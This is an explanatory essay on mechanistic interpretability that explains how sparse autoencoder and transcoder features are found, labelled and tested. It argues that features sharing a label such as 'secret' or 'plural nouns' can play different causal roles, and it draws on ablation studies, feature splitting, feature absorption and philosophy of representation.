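# When internal features share a human label but play different causal roles

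## How internal features are found, named and tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Researchers divide a network's activity into many small units called features, give each one a short description in ordinary words, and use those descriptions to reason about the network's behaviour. For example, in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) list 112 features that they linked to deception in the language model Qwen3-4B. Twenty-nine of these features share the name "secret", though they come from various layers between layer 0 and layer 22.

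The name alone does not show whether those 29 units do the same job. How researchers find and name such units helps explain why.

### The residual stream, attention heads and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of perhaps several thousand numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and whatever the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with every token in its vocabulary to score each one as a possible next token. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities.

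Most layers contain two sorts of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one: in "Mary lost her keys, so she", a head working at "she" may carry over information about Mary. The other component is a block of neurons, the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"). Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, its activation. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, the neuron then adds that number times one fixed vector to the stream. For a whole MLP block:

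$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \sum_i a_i(x_{\text{before}})\, w_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, which depends on the text, and $w_i$ is its output vector, which is fixed after training. We can therefore know what makes $a_i$ large without knowing how adding $w_i$ affects later layers, and vice versa.

Early attempts to describe neurons, the obvious units to start with, went badly. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular combination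 of many neurons, and these directions overlap. The overlaps seldom cause much interference because few concepts are present in any one text.

That account is now in dispute. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames the old results on flawed architectures and weak tools, and estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata adds that the estimate depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for analysis as the learned features described below. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, however, still assumes that neurons are polysemantic and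 that their contributions depend on context.

Some of this disagreement arises because Lim and colleagues, like most others who label units, start with a neuron's inputs, while Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The older and newer observations can both be right, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text and still add the same thing every time.

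### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Because neurons looked so unpromising, much of the work since 2023 has labelled something else. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the language model. It learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, and each entry is a feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the common form. Let $x$ be an activation vector of $D$ numbers, and let the dictionary hold $M$ features, where $M$ can be much larger than $D$. With vectors written as rows, the encoder computes

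$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}\big((x - b_{\text{pre}})\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big)\big)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = z\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ is the sparse code, with one number for each feature. Nearly all of these numbers are zero because TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the others, and ReLU zeroes any negative values that remain. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error $\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2$ small. Another version leaves out TopK and adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ to the error. Each active feature increases this penalty, so training pushes most of them to zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active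 at a time.

Each feature has one column of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The dot product of the encoder column with the activation vector determines how strongly the feature is active. The SAE then multiplies the decoder row by the feature's activation and adds the result to the reconstruction. (Papers that treat vectors as columns, including Peng and colleagues, swap "row" and "column".) The encoder and decoder weights are separate and linked only by the reconstruction error, and the formulas don't require a feature's column and row to point in the same direction.

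A transcoder has the same build and a different target. It takes in what enters an MLP block and learns to reproduce what comes out:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert \mathrm{transcoder}(x) - \mathrm{MLP}(x) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with few active features}$$

Its encoder columns therefore sit on one side of a computation and its decoder rows on the other. This lets researchers trace links from features in one layer to features in later layers and to the output. They call a diagram of these links an attribution graph. Lim and colleagues found their 112 features by following such graphs outwards from words like "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt.

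Learned features are an approximation, and for some purposes a poor one. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which SAEs did not outperform simple methods. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did not beat classifiers built on the model's raw activations, and plain prompting made a model talk about a chosen concept more effectively than its SAE feature did. They argue that SAEs are still useful, mostly when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. That seems right, but a researcher who did not choose the concept has little except the label to identify what the SAE has found.

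### How a feature gets its label

Training an SAE produces directions without names, far too many for people to go through by hand. Most projects now name them with a method that goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 described the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The method has three steps.

1. Run the model over a large body of text and record where each unit is active. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens, cut into chunks of 256.
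2. Pick texts on which the unit is active, often those on which it is most active, mark the tokens responsible, and ask a language model what the examples have in common. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, with the strength of each activation listed after the excerpt.
3. Score the answer by how well it predicts the unit's activity on other text.

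Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. Given only a label such as "references to bridges", a language model reads a passage and guesses the unit's activation at every token, high on "bridge" and near zero on "the". The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations, so a perfect label scores 1 and a useless one about 0. OpenAI's announcement of this work reported labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly.

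Simulation is expensive because the scoring model has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In their "detection" test, the scorer reads the label and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones where the feature is active. With an open model as the scorer, they estimated the cost of detection at $588 per 100,000 features, against $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. The cheaper tests do not seem to lose much accuracy. When people rated a sample of 81 labels, fuzzing scores tracked the human ratings slightly better than simulation scores did (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.60).

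Labeling costs even less, about $200 per million features by the same authors' estimate, and public collections have grown accordingly. Neuronpedia, an online library of units and their labels, had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations in November 2026, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

The choice of examples in step two affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest activations are short and specific, but don't fit the weaker activations that make up most of a feature's activity. Labels written from the whole range can be so broad that they convey little. The choice of text also matters, because a feature that is never active in it provides no examples to label. In their 131,000-feature dictionary for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in a layer were never active in the ten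 million tokens.

Newer methods do better on the same kind of test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it. Using the resulting descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that activate the neuron. But random text is an easy contrast, so a label such as "secret" might pass that test without distinguishing a feature for state secrets from one for passwords.

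All of these labels are activation-based. They come from the texts on which a unit is active, and these scores measure how well the labels predict its activity.

### Ablation, steering and the logit lens

Researchers learn what a unit does by changing it and measuring how the model's output changes. The simplest change is ablation, or setting the unit's activation to zero. Ablating an SAE feature means subtracting its decoder row, times its activation, from the residual stream. If ablating a feature lowers the logit of "Paris" after "The capital of France is", the feature was supporting that answer in that prompt.

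Ablation also shows that much neuron activity has little effect on a model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Someone who collected texts on which a neuron is active at all would therefore collect mostly cases where it made little difference.

Steering raises or lowers a unit's activation while the model writes. The best-known example is Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature: when researchers turned it up, the chatbot brought up the bridge whatever the question. Experimenters choose how much to change the activation. Lim and colleagues added or subtracted five times a feature's original activation, so a feature at 2 went to 12 or to −8. A feature that ends in a ReLU never reaches −8 in normal operation, because a ReLU outputs no negative values. Steering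 of this kind shows what a direction can do to the model when an experimenter sets its activation, which may not be what the feature does in ordinary use.

The third tool doesn't require running the model. A unit's output vector lives in the same space as the residual stream, so researchers can pass it directly to the model's final step and see which tokens' scores it would raise or lower. They call this projection onto the vocabulary the logit lens. If a feature's decoder row gives its highest scores to "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", the feature pushes the model towards naming a day of the week. An effect-based label is a description drawn from such a list or from the results of ablation or steering.

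The shortcut ignores the layers in between, which may transform what an early feature adds. Several refinements try to account for this, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) is a guide to them. One refinement, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes at a given layer affect later computation, and averages the estimate over many positions in many texts (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) found that some positions add enough noise to distort the average, and built a version that mostly discards them. Both versions use a single fixed map for each layer, so they describe what a direction tends to do, and an ablation in a particular prompt can give a different result.

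### When a unit is active and what it does

An activation-based label thus describes the texts on which a unit is active, whereas ablation and steering measure how the output changes when the unit is changed. OpenAI researchers, who built the labelling method, recognised this difference and gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. The activating texts would be the same in both cases, and the label very likely would be too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, likewise treats top-activating examples as correlational evidence and separates what makes a component active from what the component then does.

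Real units also show the gap. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its activation-based label scored 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score about 0.5. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label does not mention John.

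A good activation-based label is still useful. Tigges and colleagues ablated neurons and then restored activations that a model had predicted from the description alone. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The description was evidently good enough to predict when the neuron should be active and how strongly. But the neuron's own output vector determined what those activations did, so the result would have been the same if the description had omitted the vector's effect. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL by intervention in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, and found that even the most confident labels had little to no causal efficacy.

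## What counts as the same label and a different causal role

To claim that two of the 29 "secret" features in Qwen3-4B share a label but not a causal role, a researcher needs one test for whether the labels match and another for whether the causal roles differ. Neither test is obvious, because labels can match in wording or only in meaning, and features can differ in the size of their effects as well as the kind.

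### When two labels count as the same

The simplest test for a shared label is identical wording. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls a group of features with exactly the same label a collision cluster. Among 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, there were only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other, and 101 features across many layers of both models were labelled "plural nouns".

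McCann also measures how far a label narrows things down. Picking out one feature from 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. If $n_a$ features carry label $a$, the uncertainty that remains after reading a label is, on average,

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

which comes to 2.85 bits here. That is the same uncertainty as a free choice among about seven features. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often but did not measure them. There is one small clue in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), where a Neuronpedia query covering 282 features turned up 111 distinct descriptions, though some of the 282 may have had no description at all.

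Checking whether two labels have identical wording is easy, but it misses many labels with similar meanings. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports more than 150 features in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels mention coffee, and only three of those labels match word for word. Under a looser test, two labels are the same if they mean nearly the same thing, as "mentions of coffee and related terms" and "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" surely do. A person or a language model can judge this, but someone has to decide how similar the meanings must be.

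A third test measures whether a label helps distinguish its feature from a similar one, regardless of how the labels are worded. McCann's version, the discrimination score, pairs texts on which feature $f$ is active and a similar feature $g$ is not with texts on which $g$ is active and $f$ is not. Given only $f$'s label, a language model estimates how likely $f$ is to be active on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates $f$ gets the higher estimate, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If each feature's label scores near 0.5 against the other feature, the two labels are the same for practical purposes. McCann proposed this score but did not run it, and estimates that it would take roughly 32 times the resources of an ordinary detection score.

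Detection scores can't be used to distinguish features that share a label but play different causal roles. McCann proves that two features with the same label and the same pattern of activity on the test texts must get the same score. For example, the label "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for all 101 features.

The coffee researchers ran something close to a discrimination test by hand. Layer 18 has five coffee features with slightly different labels. For each label, they chose ten fitting terms, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture", and measured how active all five features were on every term. The matching feature was the most active in only two of the five sets. Ten terms per label is a small sample, but the labels were a poor guide to which of these features would respond most.

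### The effect vector

For causal roles we need a record of what a feature does that lets us compare it with another feature. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, give a careful recipe for SAE features. They take a context $c$ in which feature $j$ is active and run the rest of the model twice. One run starts from the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, $\hat{x}$, and the other from the same reconstruction with feature $j$ set to zero, $\hat{x}_{-j}$. If $\phi$ stands for everything from that layer to the logits, the effect of the ablation is

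$$\Delta_j(c) = \phi(\hat{x}_{-j}) - \phi(\hat{x})$$

Both runs start from the reconstruction because a comparison with the original activations would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's own errors. The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging it over a stated set of contexts $C_j$ gives the feature's effect vector:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|} \sum_{c \in C_j} \Delta_j(c)$$

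The contexts in which effects are measured are part of the definition. Ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so each feature has to be tested on texts where it is active, and these can be scarce. When Hoang and colleagues required at least eight active contexts per feature, one of their groups shrank from 12,900 features to 7,715. Two features may also have different effect vectors only because they are active in different texts, such as spy novels and questions about passwords. It is better to compare them on texts where both are active, if there are enough.

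The position where we read the logits also matters. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can change how strongly later positions attend to the position where it is active, without corresponding to any recognisable token. Logits read only at that position would miss this effect, so the measurement should include later positions. Averaging can also hide a feature's effects, because effects that vary from context to context can average to nearly zero.

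Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it makes sense to subtract the mean change across the vocabulary before comparing two vectors. This makes almost no difference when the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens and a feature affects only a few of them.

### Strength, target and sign

Suppose that four invented features, A to D, all have the label "secrecy", and that ablating them changes the logits of only three tokens.

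| Feature | reveal | hide | tomato | Length of vector | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 3 | 0 | 3.61 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2.24 | −0.99 |
| C | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.036 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each number is the change caused by removing the feature, so A's −2 on "reveal" and 3 on "hide" mean that A normally raises "reveal" by 2 and lowers "hide" by 3. A therefore pushes the model towards disclosure, while B pushes it towards concealment.

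The cosine measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their length. For A and B it is

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{(-2)(1) + (3)(-2) + (0)(0)}{\sqrt{13}\,\sqrt{5}} = \frac{-8}{8.06} \approx -0.99$$

This is sign divergence because the two features affect the same tokens in opposite directions. B's vector is also somewhat shorter than A's, but the sign matters much more to anyone planning to turn one of them down.

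C is A divided by 100, so their cosine is 1 and comparing only their directions would not distinguish them. But ablating C does almost nothing. In a real model, a vector this short might be mostly noise, and its direction would then mean little. So it helps to check the length before comparing directions, for example against the effect of removing a random direction of the same size.

A and D affect no token in common, so their cosine is 0. Like the others, D is active on texts about secrecy, but it lowers "tomato".

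Real pairs will rarely be this clear-cut. Two features might both support "hide" while only one also supports "lock", which could give a cosine of 0.7. Researchers have to choose cutoffs, and might count cosines above 0.8 as the same direction, those below −0.8 as opposite, and everything between as different targets. They might also count a tenfold gap in length as a difference in strength. These numbers are arbitrary, so researchers should report how much their results change with different cutoffs.

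Sign is the easiest of the three to miss. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an experiment that matched learned features to known ones in a toy model by the absolute value of the cosine, so a feature and its exact opposite counted as equally good matches. In one check, the true match pointed the opposite way, with a weight of −0.82. Because of this reversed sign, steering the feature "on" pushed the model in the wrong direction, and a ReLU at the output cut off the result, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

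### The divergence rate and its baseline

After classifying each pair, we can calculate the divergence rate, which is the share of same-label pairs whose roles differ. Suppose ten features have the label "secrecy", with six acting like A and four like B. Ten features make $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ pairs, and $6 \times 4 = 24$ of these contain one A-like and one B-like feature. The divergence rate is 24/45, or 53%.

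That is nearly the highest result possible with two roles, because even a five-five split gives only 25 divergent pairs. If only one of the ten features has a different role, 9 pairs diverge, a rate of 20%. Large clusters also count for more than small ones in the overall rate. In McCann's data, "plural nouns" accounts for 5,050 same-label pairs, more than all the other labels combined. Calculating a rate for each label and then averaging those rates would keep one label from dominating the result.

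Even then, we can't tell from the 53% alone whether the label is a useful guide to causal role. We also need the rate among pairs with different labels. If ten features labeled "gardening" also split six and four between the same two roles, then $6 \times 4 + 4 \times 6 = 48$ of the 100 pairs of one "secrecy" and one "gardening" feature diverge. With rates of 48% and 53%, knowing that two features share a label doesn't help us predict whether they have the same role. (The same-label rate is slightly higher only because a feature can't be paired with itself.) If all ten gardening features instead had some third role, all 100 mixed pairs would diverge, and the label would be quite informative even though the rate among the secrecy features would still be 53%.

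The choice of comparison pairs can determine the result. In the coffee study, steering features in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, while steering in late layers changed little. Two features from distant layers may therefore differ in how strongly they affect the output, whatever their labels. If the same-label pairs come from across the model and the comparison pairs come from a single layer, the labels will seem worse at predicting causal roles than they are.

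*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that comparing an effect with that of a random direction can be too weak a control. The experiments tested whether a model, when explaining an answer, uses the hint that led to that answer. In the most promising case, intervening on a direction fitted to the hint had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hints reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The equivalent control here would be to shuffle the labels among features from the same layer with similar levels of activity, recompute the divergence rate, and attribute only the difference between the two rates to the labels.

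### Coarse labels, copies and backups

Some divergence comes from bad labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions. The feature was actually for the programming language Dart, and texts generated from Neuronpedia's description did not activate it. If a feature for web page layout had the same label, the two would probably have different targets, and better labels would fix the problem. Many of the "plural nouns" features seem to have the same problem. The researchers who labelled them added notes such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts", which a list of labels leaves out.

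I would still count such pairs as divergent, because people have to work with the labels they are given, but I would keep these pairs separate from the harder kind.

 

To separate the two kinds, a researcher can write finer labels until a judge model can tell the features' texts apart, then check which pairs still share a label but play different causal roles. Finer labels might never separate a pair like A and B. If both features are active on exactly the same texts, no description of those texts can distinguish them. An SAE can contain such a pair because its encoder and decoder weights are separate.

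Features that share a label across layers are another difficult case. Of the 106 labels that McCann found on more than one feature, 60 appear in at least two layers. As McCann argues, these features must be distinct mechanisms because each SAE feature belongs to one layer, but distinct mechanisms can have the same causal role. If a feature in layer 6 and another in layer 19 both raise "coffee" by about the same amount in the same contexts, their effect vectors match and the pair doesn't diverge. McCann allows for this and suggests separating "benign" from "pernicious" collisions.

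The three Llama features labeled "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29, had different patterns of activity on the same passage and different effects when steered. The layer 29 feature is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about caskets instead of coffins.

The definition handles backups worst. Suppose feature E raises "hide" by 3, and a later feature F is inactive while E is present but raises it by 3 when E is missing. Ablating either feature alone changes nothing, because F compensates for the loss of E and is inactive when E is present. Both effect vectors are therefore zero, yet ablating the two together lowers "hide" by 3.

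The logit lens can help with E, because it ignores later layers and would still show E's push towards "hide". Joint ablation is more reliable, but testing every pair takes a lot of compute because a dictionary of 65,000 features has about two billion pairs. Features that share a label would be a reasonable place to start. Until someone runs these tests, a zero effect vector should count as "not established", the verdict Eftekharizadeh gives any failed intervention.

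### Carrying information and being used for it

Philosophers draw a related distinction when they ask what makes an inner state represent something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that Fred Dretske began with indication, where a state R indicates a condition C if, given suitable background conditions, C is certain whenever R occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as nothing else ever rings it. But representations can be wrong, and this definition leaves no room for error, so Dretske added a requirement about function. R represents C if learning or selection recruited R to indicate C and to cause some movement.

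A state can also carry information and have effects without the two being connected. Dretske's example, quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, is a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would shatter even if they meant nothing. Feature D may be like this. It carries information about secrecy and lowers "tomato", but the first fact doesn't explain the second.

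Ruth Millikan puts more weight on whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, so an activation-based label for the relevant state in its visual system would be something like "small dark moving things". Millikan says the state's content is "frog food", because the system that flicks out the tongue helped frogs survive only when there was food in front of them. If we treat a model's later layers as the consumers, A and B could have different contents even if they were active on exactly the same texts.

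The analogy with Millikan's functions is limited because they depend on what past selection favoured, while ablation measures what a unit does now. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, even though an effect vector would record only that it pumps none.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) requires a representation to carry information that the system can exploit, and to play a causal part in the behaviour that the information makes possible. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk. Someone who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but Yetman says that they still have a map. By the same reasoning, A and B could both represent secrecy even though the model uses them in opposite ways. Sign divergence therefore doesn't necessarily make a shared label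 false, but it does mean that the label leaves out how the model uses each feature.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the distinction into a test for language models. Harding's criteria are that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, that the system uses this information for its task, and that the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The test for use relies on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations. Let $h$ be the activations and $a(h)$ the activations after an intervention. For every plausible probe $g_Z$ for the property in question, and every plausible probe $g_Y$ for any other property, the intervention should satisfy

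$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

The first condition requires the probes to become less certain about the property, and the second requires their other predictions to stay roughly the same. If the model's output then gets worse, the model was using the information. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where a model must choose between "waves" and "wave". Erasing information about which nouns are singular should make that choice less accurate. But if the intervention also scrambles information about the sentence's grammatical structure, a worse answer is only weak evidence that the model was using the information about which nouns are singular.

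Ablating one SAE feature doesn't guarantee either condition. If a model has 29 "secret" features, the information may still be easy to recover from the other 28 after one is removed, and the removed direction may overlap with directions for other properties. Harding's test also gives only a yes or a no, so A and B might both count as used, while the effect vector also includes the direction of each one's effect.

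### Did the label ever claim to describe a causal role?

Someone who writes activation-based labels could object that they never claimed features with the same label play the same causal role. "Responds to fire" accurately describes both a smoke alarm and a sprinkler, and "secrecy" may likewise be true of A, B, C and D.

The objection is right about what such a label means, but problems arise when people infer effects from the label, as they often do. The coffee researchers quote a team at Anthropic who steered features to verify their interpretations. Steering can verify an interpretation only if a correct interpretation implies something about effects. McCann makes a similar point about claims that a model uses "a plural nouns feature" for some task. Strictly, such a claim means only that the model uses one of the 101 features with that name.

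Labels also differ in what they describe. The hand-labelled features in McCann's data include 25 called "promotes singular verbs", which describes an effect, and the 101 called "plural nouns", which appears to describe an input. Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing both what activates a unit and what its activation leads to. A reader can't tell which of these the label "secrecy" covers from the word alone.

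The mistake can do harm even when every label is true. Suppose an auditor wants a model to be more open, searches for "secrecy" and ablates all four features. If their effects add up, the total change is (−1.02, 1.03, 2). "Reveal" becomes less likely relative to "hide", and the model also becomes more likely to mention tomatoes.

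## Why many features end up with the same name

An auditor may find four features labelled "secrecy". Depending on why they share the name, they may be near-copies or have little in common. At least five causes are known, and most involve how researchers train SAEs rather than the language model itself.

### Larger dictionaries split concepts

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and a larger SAE often has several features where a smaller one has one. This is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier example in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three features in a larger SAE, for the letters, the digits and the encoded ASCII in such text. A labelling model could reasonably describe all three as "base64 text".

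To test whether splitting stops at some size, Leask and colleagues took eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction because they captured information it had missed. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated features it already had.

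Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one, which is sparser. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder rows of a 49,152-feature SAE, it split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder rows, but many features in the large dictionary could still be split, so they were not basic units. The researchers found no size at which a dictionary is both complete and made only of basic units.

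The colours and shapes give a rough idea of what splitting does to causal roles. Suppose that "blue", "square" and "circle" are perpendicular directions $b$, $s$ and $c$, each of length 1. The decoder rows for blue squares and blue circles then point along $b+s$ and $b+c$, and their cosine is

$$\frac{(b+s)\cdot(b+c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Both features push the model towards "blue", but only one pushes it towards "square". Splitting should therefore produce features with partly redundant roles, and finer splits should make those roles more redundant. At the extreme, Leask and colleagues show two features from SAEs of different sizes that have a cosine similarity of 0.99, are active on the same inputs and raise similar logits.

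Steering experiments give some support for redundancy. Steering methods often rank features by a statistic, such as how much their activity differs between wanted and unwanted texts, and use only the top of the list. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, included lower-ranked features whose directions were close to those of the top ones. With one ranking method, this raised the success rate for making Llama 2 7B less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%. The same change made almost no difference in Gemma 2 2B (73.77% to 73.79%). These scores are for whole sets of features, so they can't show that any two split features have the same effect.

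### General features with exceptions

Sometimes a general feature is inactive in cases its label covers because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They studied it by having a model name the first letter of words, a task where the correct answer is always known.

In one SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Feature 1085 is active on "short" and its variants. The decoder row for 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the cosine for 6510. But 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream.

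Ablating feature 1085 on "short" reduced the correct letter's lead over the other letters far more than ablating any other feature did. The ablation no longer had a significant effect when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature's decoder row beforehand, so the feature labelled "short" was supplying the first letter.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. "Short" always starts with S, so separate features for the word and for the letter would both have to be active on it. Suppose their directions are perpendicular, each has an activation of 1, and every decoder row has length 1. The penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ for the two features is then $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions gives an equally good reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. This lower-penalty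 solution leaves the general feature for the letter S at zero on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the learned version of the more general feature did not activate whenever the specific one was present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

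Their measure relies on ablation, which stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because by then attention has copied information about the first letter to a later position. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, uses projections onto the probe direction instead. That works in late layers but doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

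Absorption should cause features with the same label to play different causal roles. Suppose that two SAEs each have a feature labelled "words starting with S", but the first doesn't fire on "short" and the second doesn't fire on "snake". Ablating either feature might have the same effect on "sun", but only ablating the second would have any effect on "short". An effect vector that averages over the contexts where each feature is active would miss this difference.

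Features with different labels can also be redundant. Ablating every feature labelled "starts with S" will leave the model's information about the first letter of "short" intact. Ordinary splitting is less of a problem here because the same family of SAEs has one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L", and both are easy to find.

Gaps like these also occur outside spelling. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then measured the feature's sensitivity, the share of new texts on which it was active. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. Absorption may account for only some of these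 gaps.

### The same direction at many depths

Because the residual stream is a running sum, an SAE trained on layer 6 can find a direction that another SAE has already found in layer 5, and the two features will often get the same label.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared features across the layers of GPT-2 Small. About 87% of the features in the first layer had no close match in the second, but in later layers 60 to 70% of features persisted from one layer to the next. The pairs with the most similar directions also had similar labels, with an average label similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for the least similar pairs. Most of the pairs with the most similar directions were features for names such as "Cruz" and "Scott".

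When features share a name because the same feature repeats across layers, they should have similar targets but differ in strength and in their routes to the output. An early feature can influence many later computations, while one near the end can influence little besides the logits. The effects of ablating each feature separately may not sum to the effect of ablating both, because ablating the early one can remove the signal that activates the later one.

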